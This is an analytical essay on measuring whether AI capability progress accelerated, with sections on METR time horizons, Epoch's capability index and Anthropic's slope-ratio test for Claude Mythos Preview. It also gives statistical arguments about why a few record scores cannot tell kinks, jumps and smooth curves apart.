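Here b is the quality of the underlying language model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and g and c are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves, and r counts only for reasoning models. When one technology levels off, rapid improvement in the other can keep the product growing. Because the added reasoning term starts with o1-preview, this model's curve can jump or speed up in 2024, unlike the single S-curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r.

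The fitted model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The seven-month trend, extended from GPT-5, reaches 6.7 hours by that date. Both technologies, b and r, would then have been past their halfway points, so each could at most double again, and the ceiling must be below 27 hours. The 55% adjustment for the newer suite raises that bound to 41 hours, just over a 40-hour working week. The model's actual ceiling is probably much lower. If b had nearly levelled off by mid-2026, only r could still double, and the adjusted ceiling would be about 21 hours.

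So GPT-6 Astra probably exceeded this model's ceiling too, but only by a factor of about two, which is within the usual error of a horizon estimate. The idea behind the model is even harder to refute, because it implies a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrives, and any further growth could be attributed to a third technology. To test the idea, someone would have to name the technologies and their inflection points in advance, as Ge and colleagues did for reasoning. They put that inflection point at 6 June 2026, and five months later METR was still reporting a doubling every 3.6 months.

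## Claude Mythos Preview: a break at the last data point

METR's record had almost two years of models after its supposed break in 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic had to judge a possible break with only one model after it, Claude Mythos Preview. The company announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners because of its skill at exploiting software flaws. Its overall score was well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models.

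### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduces the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that adds the company's own benchmarks. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

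To test for acceleration, Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and kept only the models that advanced its own frontier. It then fitted one line to the scores before a break date and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. It tried three break dates, corresponding to the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best one. The ratios were between 1.86 and 4.3.

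| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

### Why the latest break gives the largest ratio

If the break is at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on only two models, released 61 days apart. A one-point error in the difference between their scores changes that slope by 6 points a year, more than a third of the old trend.

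The slope ratio depends on the date of the break, even if the scores are exact. Suppose the last model is e points above the old line, the old line rises by b points a year, and the break comes g years before the last model. If the new segment starts on the old line and passes through the last score, the slope ratio is 1 + e/(bg). A smaller g gives a larger ratio because the same excess has to build up in less time.

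Anthropic published figures for e and b when it released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. A line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. The next table applies the formula to those two numbers.

| Time from break to Mythos Preview | Points a year after the break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
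| 1 month | 83 | 6.1 |
| 2 months | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 31 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 25 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 19 | 1.4 |

Opus 4.5 came out four and a half months before Mythos Preview, which would give a ratio of about 2.2. But a segment that starts there also has to fit Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was on the old line, it lowers the ratio to about 1.9, close to Anthropic's 1.86. A single high score therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between the break dates.

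For a break at Opus 4.6, the formula gives 3.6, not Anthropic's original 4.3. The old slope also fell in those nine days, from 15.7 to 13.6 points a year, probably because every update of the index re-estimates all the scores.

The ratio also depends on the announcement date. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. If the company had announced the model a month later with the same score, the ratio for the break at Opus 4.6 would have been 2.4.

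With nine models, the usual 15% trim would exclude a break that has only one model after it.

A single high score also cannot show what kind of break occurred. A jump of 5.8 points and a kink at Opus 4.6 both fit the score exactly. Mythos Preview may instead have been an outlier, with no change in the trend.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic recalculated the ratio after removing groups of benchmarks and models, and describes it as relatively stable. In its conclusion, it writes more cautiously that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. The ratio was above 1 for all three break dates, but its size depended on choices that Anthropic had no strong reason for.

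Anthropic also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then. This tests whether the newest model always looks unusually strong when it comes out, for instance because developers test it on the benchmarks where they expect progress. If every earlier model had also looked like a break on its release date, the result for Mythos Preview would mean little. Refitting is a better safeguard than removing benchmarks because it repeats the test under the conditions in which Anthropic used it. It still cannot show whether an unusual model is the start of a new trend.

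Anthropic was most worried about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, and near the top of a benchmark small differences in accuracy become large differences on the index. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI is in the public index, going from 50% to 52% adds about 0.4 points, while going from 97% to 99% adds about 5, nearly the whole distance between Mythos Preview and the old line.

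The published intervals probably understate this uncertainty. Anthropic computed them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because these subsets overlap, the spread across them may be only half the true error, as with the break dates for METR's horizons. Comparisons between two Claude models should be more accurate than the separate intervals suggest, because a poor choice of benchmarks would often shift both scores in the same direction.

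### The models that followed

Anthropic released the next frontier model on 9 June in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is available only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair puts Mythos 5 at 161.3 on the AECI and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9. The gain of 2.4 points in 63 days equals 13.8 points a year, which is almost exactly the old slope.

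Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a score of 162.1. The next table compares both scores with forecasts that start from Mythos Preview's June score. The forecasts for an outlier and for a jump use the old slope of 13.6 points a year, and the other two use Anthropic's slopes after each break.

| Description of Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, 9 June | Opus 5, 24 July |
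|---|---|---|
| Outlier, with a return to the old line | 155.5 | 157.1 |
| Jump | 161.3 | 162.9 |
| Kink at Opus 4.5 | 163.9 | 167.4 |
| Kink at Opus 4.6 | 170.5 | 178.9 |
| Actual score | 161.3 | 162.1 |
| Published 95% interval | 157.3 to 165.4 | 158.0 to 167.3 |

The jump gives the best forecasts of both scores, and the forecasts from a kink at Opus 4.6 are far too high. The evidence against a kink at Opus 4.5 or an outlier is weaker. The line for a kink at Opus 4.5 passes about a point below Mythos Preview, so its forecasts should be about a point lower than those in the table, which puts both within the published intervals. The outlier forecasts are just below the intervals, but would be inside them if the intervals were twice as wide. The jump's nearly perfect forecast for Mythos 5 was partly luck, since an error of two points in the gap between the two Mythos models would change the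 measured slope by about 12 points a year.

The slope ratio also suggests a jump. With the old line fixed and the break kept at Opus 4.6, adding Mythos 5 lowers the ratio from 3.6 to about 2.5, and adding Opus 5 lowers it to about 2.1. After a kink, the ratio would stay roughly constant as new models arrived. After a jump, it falls towards 1 because the same excess is spread over a longer time.

Anthropic reached the same view in June, saying Mythos Preview had "simply shifted up" its trend since Claude 3 Opus. It argued that if gains were compounding from one model to the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old line than Mythos Preview was. In July it again saw no further change of slope, but added that "the picture is not conclusive".

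Anthropic did not use Opus 5 to calculate the slope ratio, although the model's score was nominally the highest so far. It treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model because its 0.8-point lead over Mythos 5 was well within the error. The usual rule for a record series would have included it.

The next release, on 1 September, was Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again two forms of one model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, describes the AECI score as "right on its Mythos-era trend". In its *System Card* (2026) for the release, Anthropic judges the model's ability to speed up the company's research to be in line with current trends. Both descriptions fit a jump followed by steady progress at the old rate, but they would also fit a straight line through the Mythos models that is somewhat steeper than the old trend.

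By November the public index showed a different pattern. Anthropic's best score on it rose by about 27 points a year from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (between 25 and 30 after allowing for Epoch AI's change of method), compared with about 16 before Fable 5. Either a second jump or a steeper slope would explain the difference, and once again the evidence for it comes from the last model in the series.

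### Whether a larger model belongs in the same series

Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old line, within the margin of error. Anthropic compared three models on a smaller set of 11 evaluations when it released Opus 4.8 in May. Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. The two Opus models came out six weeks apart, so the 1.4-point gain between them equals about 12 points a year, close to the old slope.

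Neither Opus model affected the slope ratio, because neither beat Mythos Preview. This is a general weakness of testing for a jump with a series of record scores. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend would take about five months to reach Mythos Preview's level, in early September 2026. Until then, a model exactly on the trend would have scored too low to enter the series, so the series could not have shown a return to trend even if one had happened. Anthropic plotted the two Opus models separately, so readers could see the evidence, but its main statistic did not include them.

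*Opus 4.7 Part 1* takes the result for Opus 4.7 as support for the view that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. If so, the series combines steady improvement in methods with a decision to build a bigger model. A company that had built the bigger model a year earlier would have had the jump a year earlier, even if its methods were improving at the same rate. Separate lines for the two model classes would then describe the history better, much as Epoch AI's reasoning split does for the public index.

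In July, though, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old trend, by about 5 points. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that Anthropic presented it as equal to or better than Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price. The lower price suggests a smaller model, though price is only a rough guide to size, so the score makes it harder to attribute the higher level to size alone. Anthropic might have applied methods from the Mythos models to the Opus class, or used the larger models to help train the smaller one. In either case, the Opus class jumped about three and a half months after the frontier did.

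A series of models of similar size or cost is better for measuring how fast methods improve. But an analyst judging what the most capable system can do has to include the larger model, because the risks it poses do not depend on why it is capable.

### The threshold for doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic measured the slope because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. The policy includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which better models speed up the work that produces still better ones.

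The slope ratio was 1.86 with one break date and 4.3 with another, so whether it exceeded 2 depended on the date. Anthropic's decision also depended on the cause of the acceleration, because the policy counts only acceleration caused by AI. More staff or computing power could also make a company's models improve faster.

Anthropic planned to use the measurement mainly to rule out acceleration, because if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. The measurement is too noisy to rule it out quickly. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, doubling the pace would add 2.3 points in two months, which is less than the usual error in one model's score. The doubled pace would take about five months to add as many points as separate Mythos Preview from the old trend line.

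The April test did find a bend, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused it. The most direct was that interviews with the researchers involved had traced the gains to human work done without much help from AI. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic kept the details confidential, though it shared some with external reviewers.

Anthropic also pointed out that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from its predecessors, and its own effect would appear only in later models. This is correct, so the April measurement could not show whether Mythos Preview would cross the threshold. Mythos 5 was the first real evidence on that question, and by June Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for only three and a half months.

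The third reason came from a staff survey, in which employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold.

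The weak point in this calculation is the relation between productivity and progress, which nobody has measured well. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a fortyfold productivity gain doubles progress, the power is about 0.19 and a fourfold gain speeds up progress only 1.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt estimated instead that a fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.75 times, which implies a power of about 0.4. Productivity would then need to rise only five to six times to double progress. Depending on the power, the survey result is therefore either far from the threshold or fairly near it.

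Finally, Anthropic followed up on early reports that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, and that in some cases the model had carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that this check was biased, because it covered claimed successes but not cases where staff had noticed no contribution.

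Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It based this mainly on its daily experience that the model was far from able to replace senior researchers, rather than on the slope. METR, by contrast, attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 to AI. A human discovery could produce a single jump like the one in the AECI scores up to July, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising the slope.

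## Why few data points cannot settle the shape

Two later releases were enough to make the steepest kink at Claude Mythos Preview very unlikely, but the 17 ECI records of December 2025 could hardly distinguish a kink from a parabola. Whether data can distinguish two curves depends on how far apart the curves are compared with the scatter of the scores. For simple curves, that distance has an exact formula.

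### The distance between a kink and its rivals

Suppose scores arrive at even intervals from h years before a kink to h years after it, and the slope rises by c points a year at the kink. With time t counted from the kink, the extra growth is zero before it and ct after it. This is the same as

ct/2 + c|t|/2

The first part is a straight line, so a straight-line fit can match it exactly. The second part is a V with its lowest point at the kink. The line that best fits the V is horizontal, at the V's average height of ch/4. The values of |t| are spread evenly from 0 to h, so their standard deviation is h/√12. The root-mean-square gap between the kinked curve and its best-fitting line is c/2 times this, which is ch/√48, or about 0.144ch.

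A parabola comes much closer, because its t² term rises on both sides of the kink as the V does. The squared correlation between |t| and t² is their squared covariance divided by the product of their variances:

(h³/12)² / (h²/12 × 4h⁴/45) = 15/16

The best parabola leaves 1/16 of the squared gap, so the root-mean-square gap falls to a quarter of its former size, or about 0.036ch.

A jump of size d in the middle of the record tilts the best line, so the line is too high just before the jump and too low just after it. The gap is 0.25d. Adding a t² term does not improve the fit, because the term has the same value at equal distances before and after the jump, while the misfit has opposite signs there.

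| True history | Closest rival | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kink | Line | 0.144ch |
| Kink | Parabola | 0.036ch |
| Jump | Line or parabola | 0.250d |
| Jump | Kink at any date | 0.236d |

A jump is thus almost as distinct from a kink as from a line. The difficult comparison is between a kink and smooth acceleration.

### How many scores the comparison needs

If the errors are independent and normal with scatter σ, n scores favour the true curve over its rival by an expected log-likelihood of

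n × gap² / (2σ²)

The number of scores needed to tell two shapes apart is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between them. The gap between a kink and a parabola is a quarter of the gap between a kink and a line, so telling a kink from a parabola takes 16 times as many scores.

In Epoch AI's December 2025 fit, the slope rose by about 7.1 points a year near the middle of a four-year record, so the slope change c is 7.1 and the half-length h is about 2 years. The published AIC is 43.6 with four parameters, so 17 ln σ² = 43.6 − 8 and the scatter σ is 2.85 points. With these values of c and h, the kinked curve differs from the best-fitting straight line by about 2.05 points and from the best-fitting parabola by only 0.51.

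A reasonable target is a log-likelihood gain of 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. Reaching it takes about 12 scores when the alternative model is a line and about 186 when it is a parabola. The record series had 17 scores, which is more than the first comparison needs but far fewer than the second.

The requirement falls with the square of the scatter:

| Scatter in ECI points | Basis | Scores needed against a line | Scores needed against a parabola |
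|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | All 17 records, corrected for the four fitted parameters | 15 | 243 |
| 2.85 | All 17 records, from the AIC | 12 | 186 |
| 1.6 | Records after the April 2024 break | 4 | 59 |
| 1.2 | The 13 reasoning records of September 2026 | 2 | 33 |

The smallest numbers of scores needed to favor a kinked line over a straight one are not practical, because a kinked line with a fitted date and scatter already has five parameters. Seventeen scores would give odds of 20 to 1 against a parabola only if the scatter were below 0.9 points. Better measurement of the older models would help, but even if their scores scattered as little as those of the newer models, the series would need more than three times as many records as it had.

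These are expected gains, and chance can reverse them. If the true history were a kink at a known date, the parabola would still fit better about 11% of the time with 186 scores and about 35% of the time with 17.

For telling a kink from a parabola, waiting longer helps more than collecting scores faster. The gap between a kink and its best parabola grows in proportion to h. If records arrive at a steady rate, their number does too, so the expected gain grows with the cube of h. At the ECI's rate of about 4.3 records a year, a gain of 3 would take 4.4 years on each side of the kink and 38 records in all, assuming neither slope changes during those nearly nine years. For a jump, a wider window helps only by adding records, because the gap stays at 0.25d however long the series runs.

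A history with both a jump and a kink is easier to recognise than one with a kink alone. When both occur in the middle of the record, their squared gaps from the best parabola add. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the reasoning split has a jump of 4.7 points and a slope change of 7.8 points a year. Over a four-year window, the jump would supply about four-fifths of the squared gap, and at a scatter of 2.85, reaching the target would take about 29 scores instead of the 186 needed for the kink alone. Much more of the evidence for reasoning models as a special event would therefore come from the jump in September 2024 than from the steeper slope that followed.

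### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the break date is known, the errors are independent with equal scatter, and the segments on either side of the kink are exactly straight. It also assumes that the kink is in the middle of the record, where a parabola approximates it well. Compared with a kink in the middle, one three-quarters of the way through takes 2.4 times as many scores to distinguish from a line, but only half as many to distinguish from a parabola. An exponential or a hyperbola may approximate a late kink better than a parabola does, though, because it bends most towards the end.

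The real ECI dates are very unevenly spaced. Four of the 17 records fall within the first 97 days, and GPT-4 is the only one in the next 23 months. Repeating the calculation with the actual dates gives an expected gain of 6.1 over a line and 0.34 over a parabola, compared with 4.4 and 0.27 for even spacing. The uneven dates help slightly on average, but they make the answer depend on very few models.

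GPT-4 alone accounts for 45% of the squared gap between the kinked curve and the parabola closest to it. The two curves differ by only 1.6 points on GPT-4's release date, while GPT-4's 90% interval in the December data is 18 points wide.

The kink's lead over the parabola was larger than expected, at 2.3 in log-likelihood before any penalty for its extra parameter. About two-fifths of this lead comes from GPT-4, because it scored 5.3 points above the kinked line at a date where the parabola is even lower. An unusually good model, or an overestimate of its ability, would have had the same effect.

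### Why records have dependent errors

When a series keeps only record scores, each error depends on the one before it. After a model well above the trend, such as Mythos Preview, later models that are on trend don't enter the series until the trend catches up with its score. After GPT-4, the kinked line took almost eight months to catch up.

This selection can also make a straight trend look bent. After one lucky early score, the record stays flat and then resumes its climb, which looks like a slow period followed by a fast one. A rise in the number of releases has a similar effect, as it may have had in the ImageNet contest. Epoch AI's daily interpolation cannot add back the models that missed the record or correct for the advantage of having more attempts.

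Successive records may also come from the same company. OpenAI set four consecutive ECI records in 2025 with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If a company finds an unusually good training method, that method may put several of its models above the trend, and an analyst who treats those models as independent data points will overstate the evidence for a break.

Climate researchers have studied this problem with much longer records. In *Distinguishing Trends and Shifts from Memory in Climate Data*, Beaulieu and Killick (2018) simulated 1,000 series of 116 yearly values. The underlying average never changed, but each value depended partly on the previous year's, a pattern called autocorrelation. A widely used method that assumes independent values found at least one false break in 96% of the series.

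The same effect changed their account of real temperatures. A model without autocorrelation placed trend changes around 1906, 1945 and 1977. For most datasets, a model with autocorrelation fitted better and needed only one change, in 1962 or 1972. Beaulieu and Killick also warn that agreement among their five temperature datasets is not independent confirmation, because the datasets share many observations. The same caution applies to the ECI and METR's horizons.

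Even a long record may leave room for dispute. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) looked for a faster rate of warming after the 1970s in temperatures from 1850 to 2023 and did not detect one. Beaulieu said in Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds* that an acceleration might exist without yet being statistically detectable. By March 2026, RealClimate (2026) had cited a new paper by Foster and Rahmstorf that reported a significant acceleration. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 study, was still less sure, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

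For the ECI, the correlation between each record's distance from the kinked line and the next record's is 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.24, so the true correlation could be zero or above 0.5. If it were 0.55, the value Beaulieu and Killick found for a Pacific climate index, 17 scores would estimate an average about as precisely as five independent ones. The series is too short to show how much the correlation between its errors weakens the evidence.

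### Errors that more models do not remove

Some errors affect many models at once, and their effect on the curve's shape depends on which models share them. If every model has the same error, the whole curve moves up or down but keeps its shape. If only the models after a certain date have it, the error looks exactly like a jump, and if it grows steadily after that date, it looks like a kink. Adding more models with the same error makes the false break look more certain.

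METR's horizons for 2025 were exposed to this problem. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post, notes that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but on none of the six that take two to four. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, which the post suggests Anthropic may have avoided in training. If these 14 tasks were unusually hard or easy for their length, the horizons of several successive record models would have been wrong in the same direction.

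The post also questions METR's use of a logistic success curve, but this criticism is weaker because the choice of curve matters less than the choice of tasks. A METR employee replied with a different curve that gave the same exponential trend. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and found wider intervals but a similar overall trend.

METR (2026) acknowledges that its developers mostly build tasks that current models cannot do but that models may be able to do one or two years from now. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the tasks are resampled separately for each model, so the published intervals do not show which errors are correlated. An analyst would need those correlations to judge an apparent bend in the trend.

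Shared errors affect the long-run slope much less than the slope over a short period. METR notes that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of two, the total would change by one doubling in 13. But the horizon doubled fewer than two times from o1 to GPT-5, so the same error confined to that period would account for more than half of the growth. METR can therefore be confident in a doubling time measured over six years, while the speed-up since 2024 remains open to question.

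### Benchmarks that arrive with the models

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests how measurement could have produced the 2024 kink on two indices at once. In 2024, as the first reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that the ECI benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate strong from weak models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, or about twice as sharply without a statistical adjustment that pulls the estimates together. If new tests concentrate on what new models do best, index scores may accelerate even if general ability does not.

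METR's suite could have a similar join. It combines very short software actions with longer tasks that require many actions in sequence. Small improvements multiply over a sequence. If the success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. The longer tasks should therefore separate models more sharply. Lewis finds that progress on the suite speeds up around the point where models can already complete the short actions and start to improve on the longer tasks.

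WeirdML fits this account because it is a single benchmark without such a join and showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's test. But the result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions.

Lewis describes the evidence as far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really be sharper, in which case the index's slope parameters could correct for the difference properly. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp because most testing involves recent models, whose scores near the top of those benchmarks give little information about the slopes. Lewis did not try to settle the matter by refitting the ECI with only earlier or only later benchmarks, reasoning that sparser data could hide a real change of trend as easily as a false one.

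Anthropic partly addresses this problem by refitting its index at each past release date, which removes benchmarks that did not exist yet. The refitted index still includes benchmarks that researchers had already designed with the next models in mind.

### Changes of scale

Even with perfect measurements, whether progress appears to accelerate would depend on the scale of the vertical axis, because any smooth acceleration becomes a straight line on a suitable scale. Exponential growth is straight on a log scale, and an analyst can straighten any other rising curve by replacing each score with the date at which the curve reaches it.

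A true kink remains when scores are converted to a smooth new scale. The conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A jump also remains, because an increasing scale gives different scores different values, although it can shrink the distance between them.

The invented record of 100, 112 and 140 in years 0, 2 and 4 shows how sparse data hide this difference. The parabola 100 + 2t + 2t² passes through all three scores. Relabelling each score with the year in which the parabola reaches it turns the record into 0, 2 and 4, which is a straight line.

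Suppose the true history was a kink, with growth of 6 points a year before year 2 and 14 points a year after it. The scores in years 1 and 3 would then have been 106 and 126, or 1.30 and 3.14 on the new scale. These points do not lie on the line, and the slopes immediately before and after year 2 are 0.6 and 1.4, still in the ratio of 6 to 14. An analyst with only the original three scores would see neither the departure from the line nor the change in slope.

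In any record series, each score is higher than the last, so some smooth scale always puts all the scores exactly on a straight line against time. Only scores close to the break on both sides could show that this scale fails to straighten the series there.

Slope ratios provide a rough test of whether several indices are smooth rescalings of a single ability with one true kink, because such indices would all show the same ratio at the break. Epoch AI found a ratio of 1.85 for the ECI at a break in April 2024, and 1.4 for METR's horizons at a break in October 2024. Korenblit took Moss's model of METR's results and added a broken line, which Moss had left out. That put the break in early 2024, with slopes of 0.41 and 3.14, a ratio of 7.7. WeirdML showed no change in slope, a ratio of 1.

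The estimates are too uncertain for this disagreement to rule out a common kink. The ECI's interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and Korenblit's broken line received only 64% of the weight in a comparison with a straight line, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win". The ratios of fitted lines are also averages over several years, so a change of scale can alter them even when it doesn't change the ratio at the break. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that one sharp change in a single underlying ability explains the results on all these measures.

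### Whether capability has a natural scale

Lewis argues that no available scale measures capability itself. Showing that capability has accelerated requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of heating. A test score can show that one model is better than another, but answering six questions out of ten correctly does not make someone 50% better at mathematics than a person who answers four.

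The logistic curve assumed by the ECI sets the size of its units. The index also assumes that this curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all relate to ability in the same way. Without the assumption of a shared shape, the data determine only the order of the models, which is not enough to calculate a rate of change.

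Time horizons are measured in hours, which are equal units. Lewis accepts this but objects to treating hours as units of capability. METR's horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, so if hours measured capability, that one update would be a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need to complete a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in hours. On METR's suite, each additional six percentage points in the share of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

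Lewis agrees that replacing the logistic curve would change the details of the ECI but not its overall pattern, and reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' scores and their ranks. This supports the reply that reasonable scales do not differ very much, but the correlation is weak support for a claim about curvature, because a gently bending parabola also correlates almost perfectly with a straight line.

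A better reply is to state the claim in the measure's own units. "The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled faster since 2024" does not require a scale of general capability, and its truth does not depend on how hours relate to intelligence. Lewis grants that doing tasks twice as long is a plausible meaning of being twice as productive. METR likewise presents the horizon as a way to relate benchmark results to human work, and treats its slope as more important than any single model's value. However, the claim covers only the kinds of task in the suite.

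The objection is also weaker against a sharp break, because a real kink in capability in 2024 would appear on every smooth scale. But the calculation for the ECI shows that the records are far from establishing a sharp break, and a change of scale can create or remove a gradual bend. If a scale has a join of its own, as Lewis suspects METR's suite does, it could also create a sharp break.

### The main obstacle in each case

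The six cases had different weaknesses, so more scores of the same kind would not have helped them all equally.

| Case | Main obstacle | Most useful extra evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Two contests before AlexNet | Results from several earlier years on the same task |
| Telephone speech | No scores on the test set from 2003 to 2010 | A run of the best 2004 system on Hub5 2000 |
| ECI records to December 2025 | A kink and a parabola only half a point apart | A longer record on both sides of 2024 |
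| Forecasts on four measures | Overlapping test periods, and a dividing line chosen afterwards | New records forecast with curves fixed in advance |
| METR time horizons | Errors shared by the newest models | Human times for many more long tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | One score after the break | The next few releases |

For ImageNet, the position of the break mattered more than the number of scores. If the same change of slope had come in the middle of the eight contests instead of at the second, the squared gap from a straight line would have been 4.3 times as large. With the same scatter, the expected evidence would have increased by the same factor.

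The error rate on telephone speech fell from 16.1% to 5.1% after 2011, far more than any plausible sampling error, so testing on more calls would have added little. Only scores from the missing years could show whether a model of this history needs one kink or two.

New records will gradually make the forecast tests less dependent on one another, but waiting will do less to solve METR's problem. Each new suite adds longer tasks, and if people have not completed most of them, a new record may extend both the trend and its error.

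Mythos Preview started with the least evidence after its break, but part of the question was settled fastest in its case. By the time Mythos 5 came out, the jump and kink models with a break at Claude Opus 4.6 already gave forecasts nine points apart, roughly 18 times the typical distance between the ECI's kink and its closest parabola.
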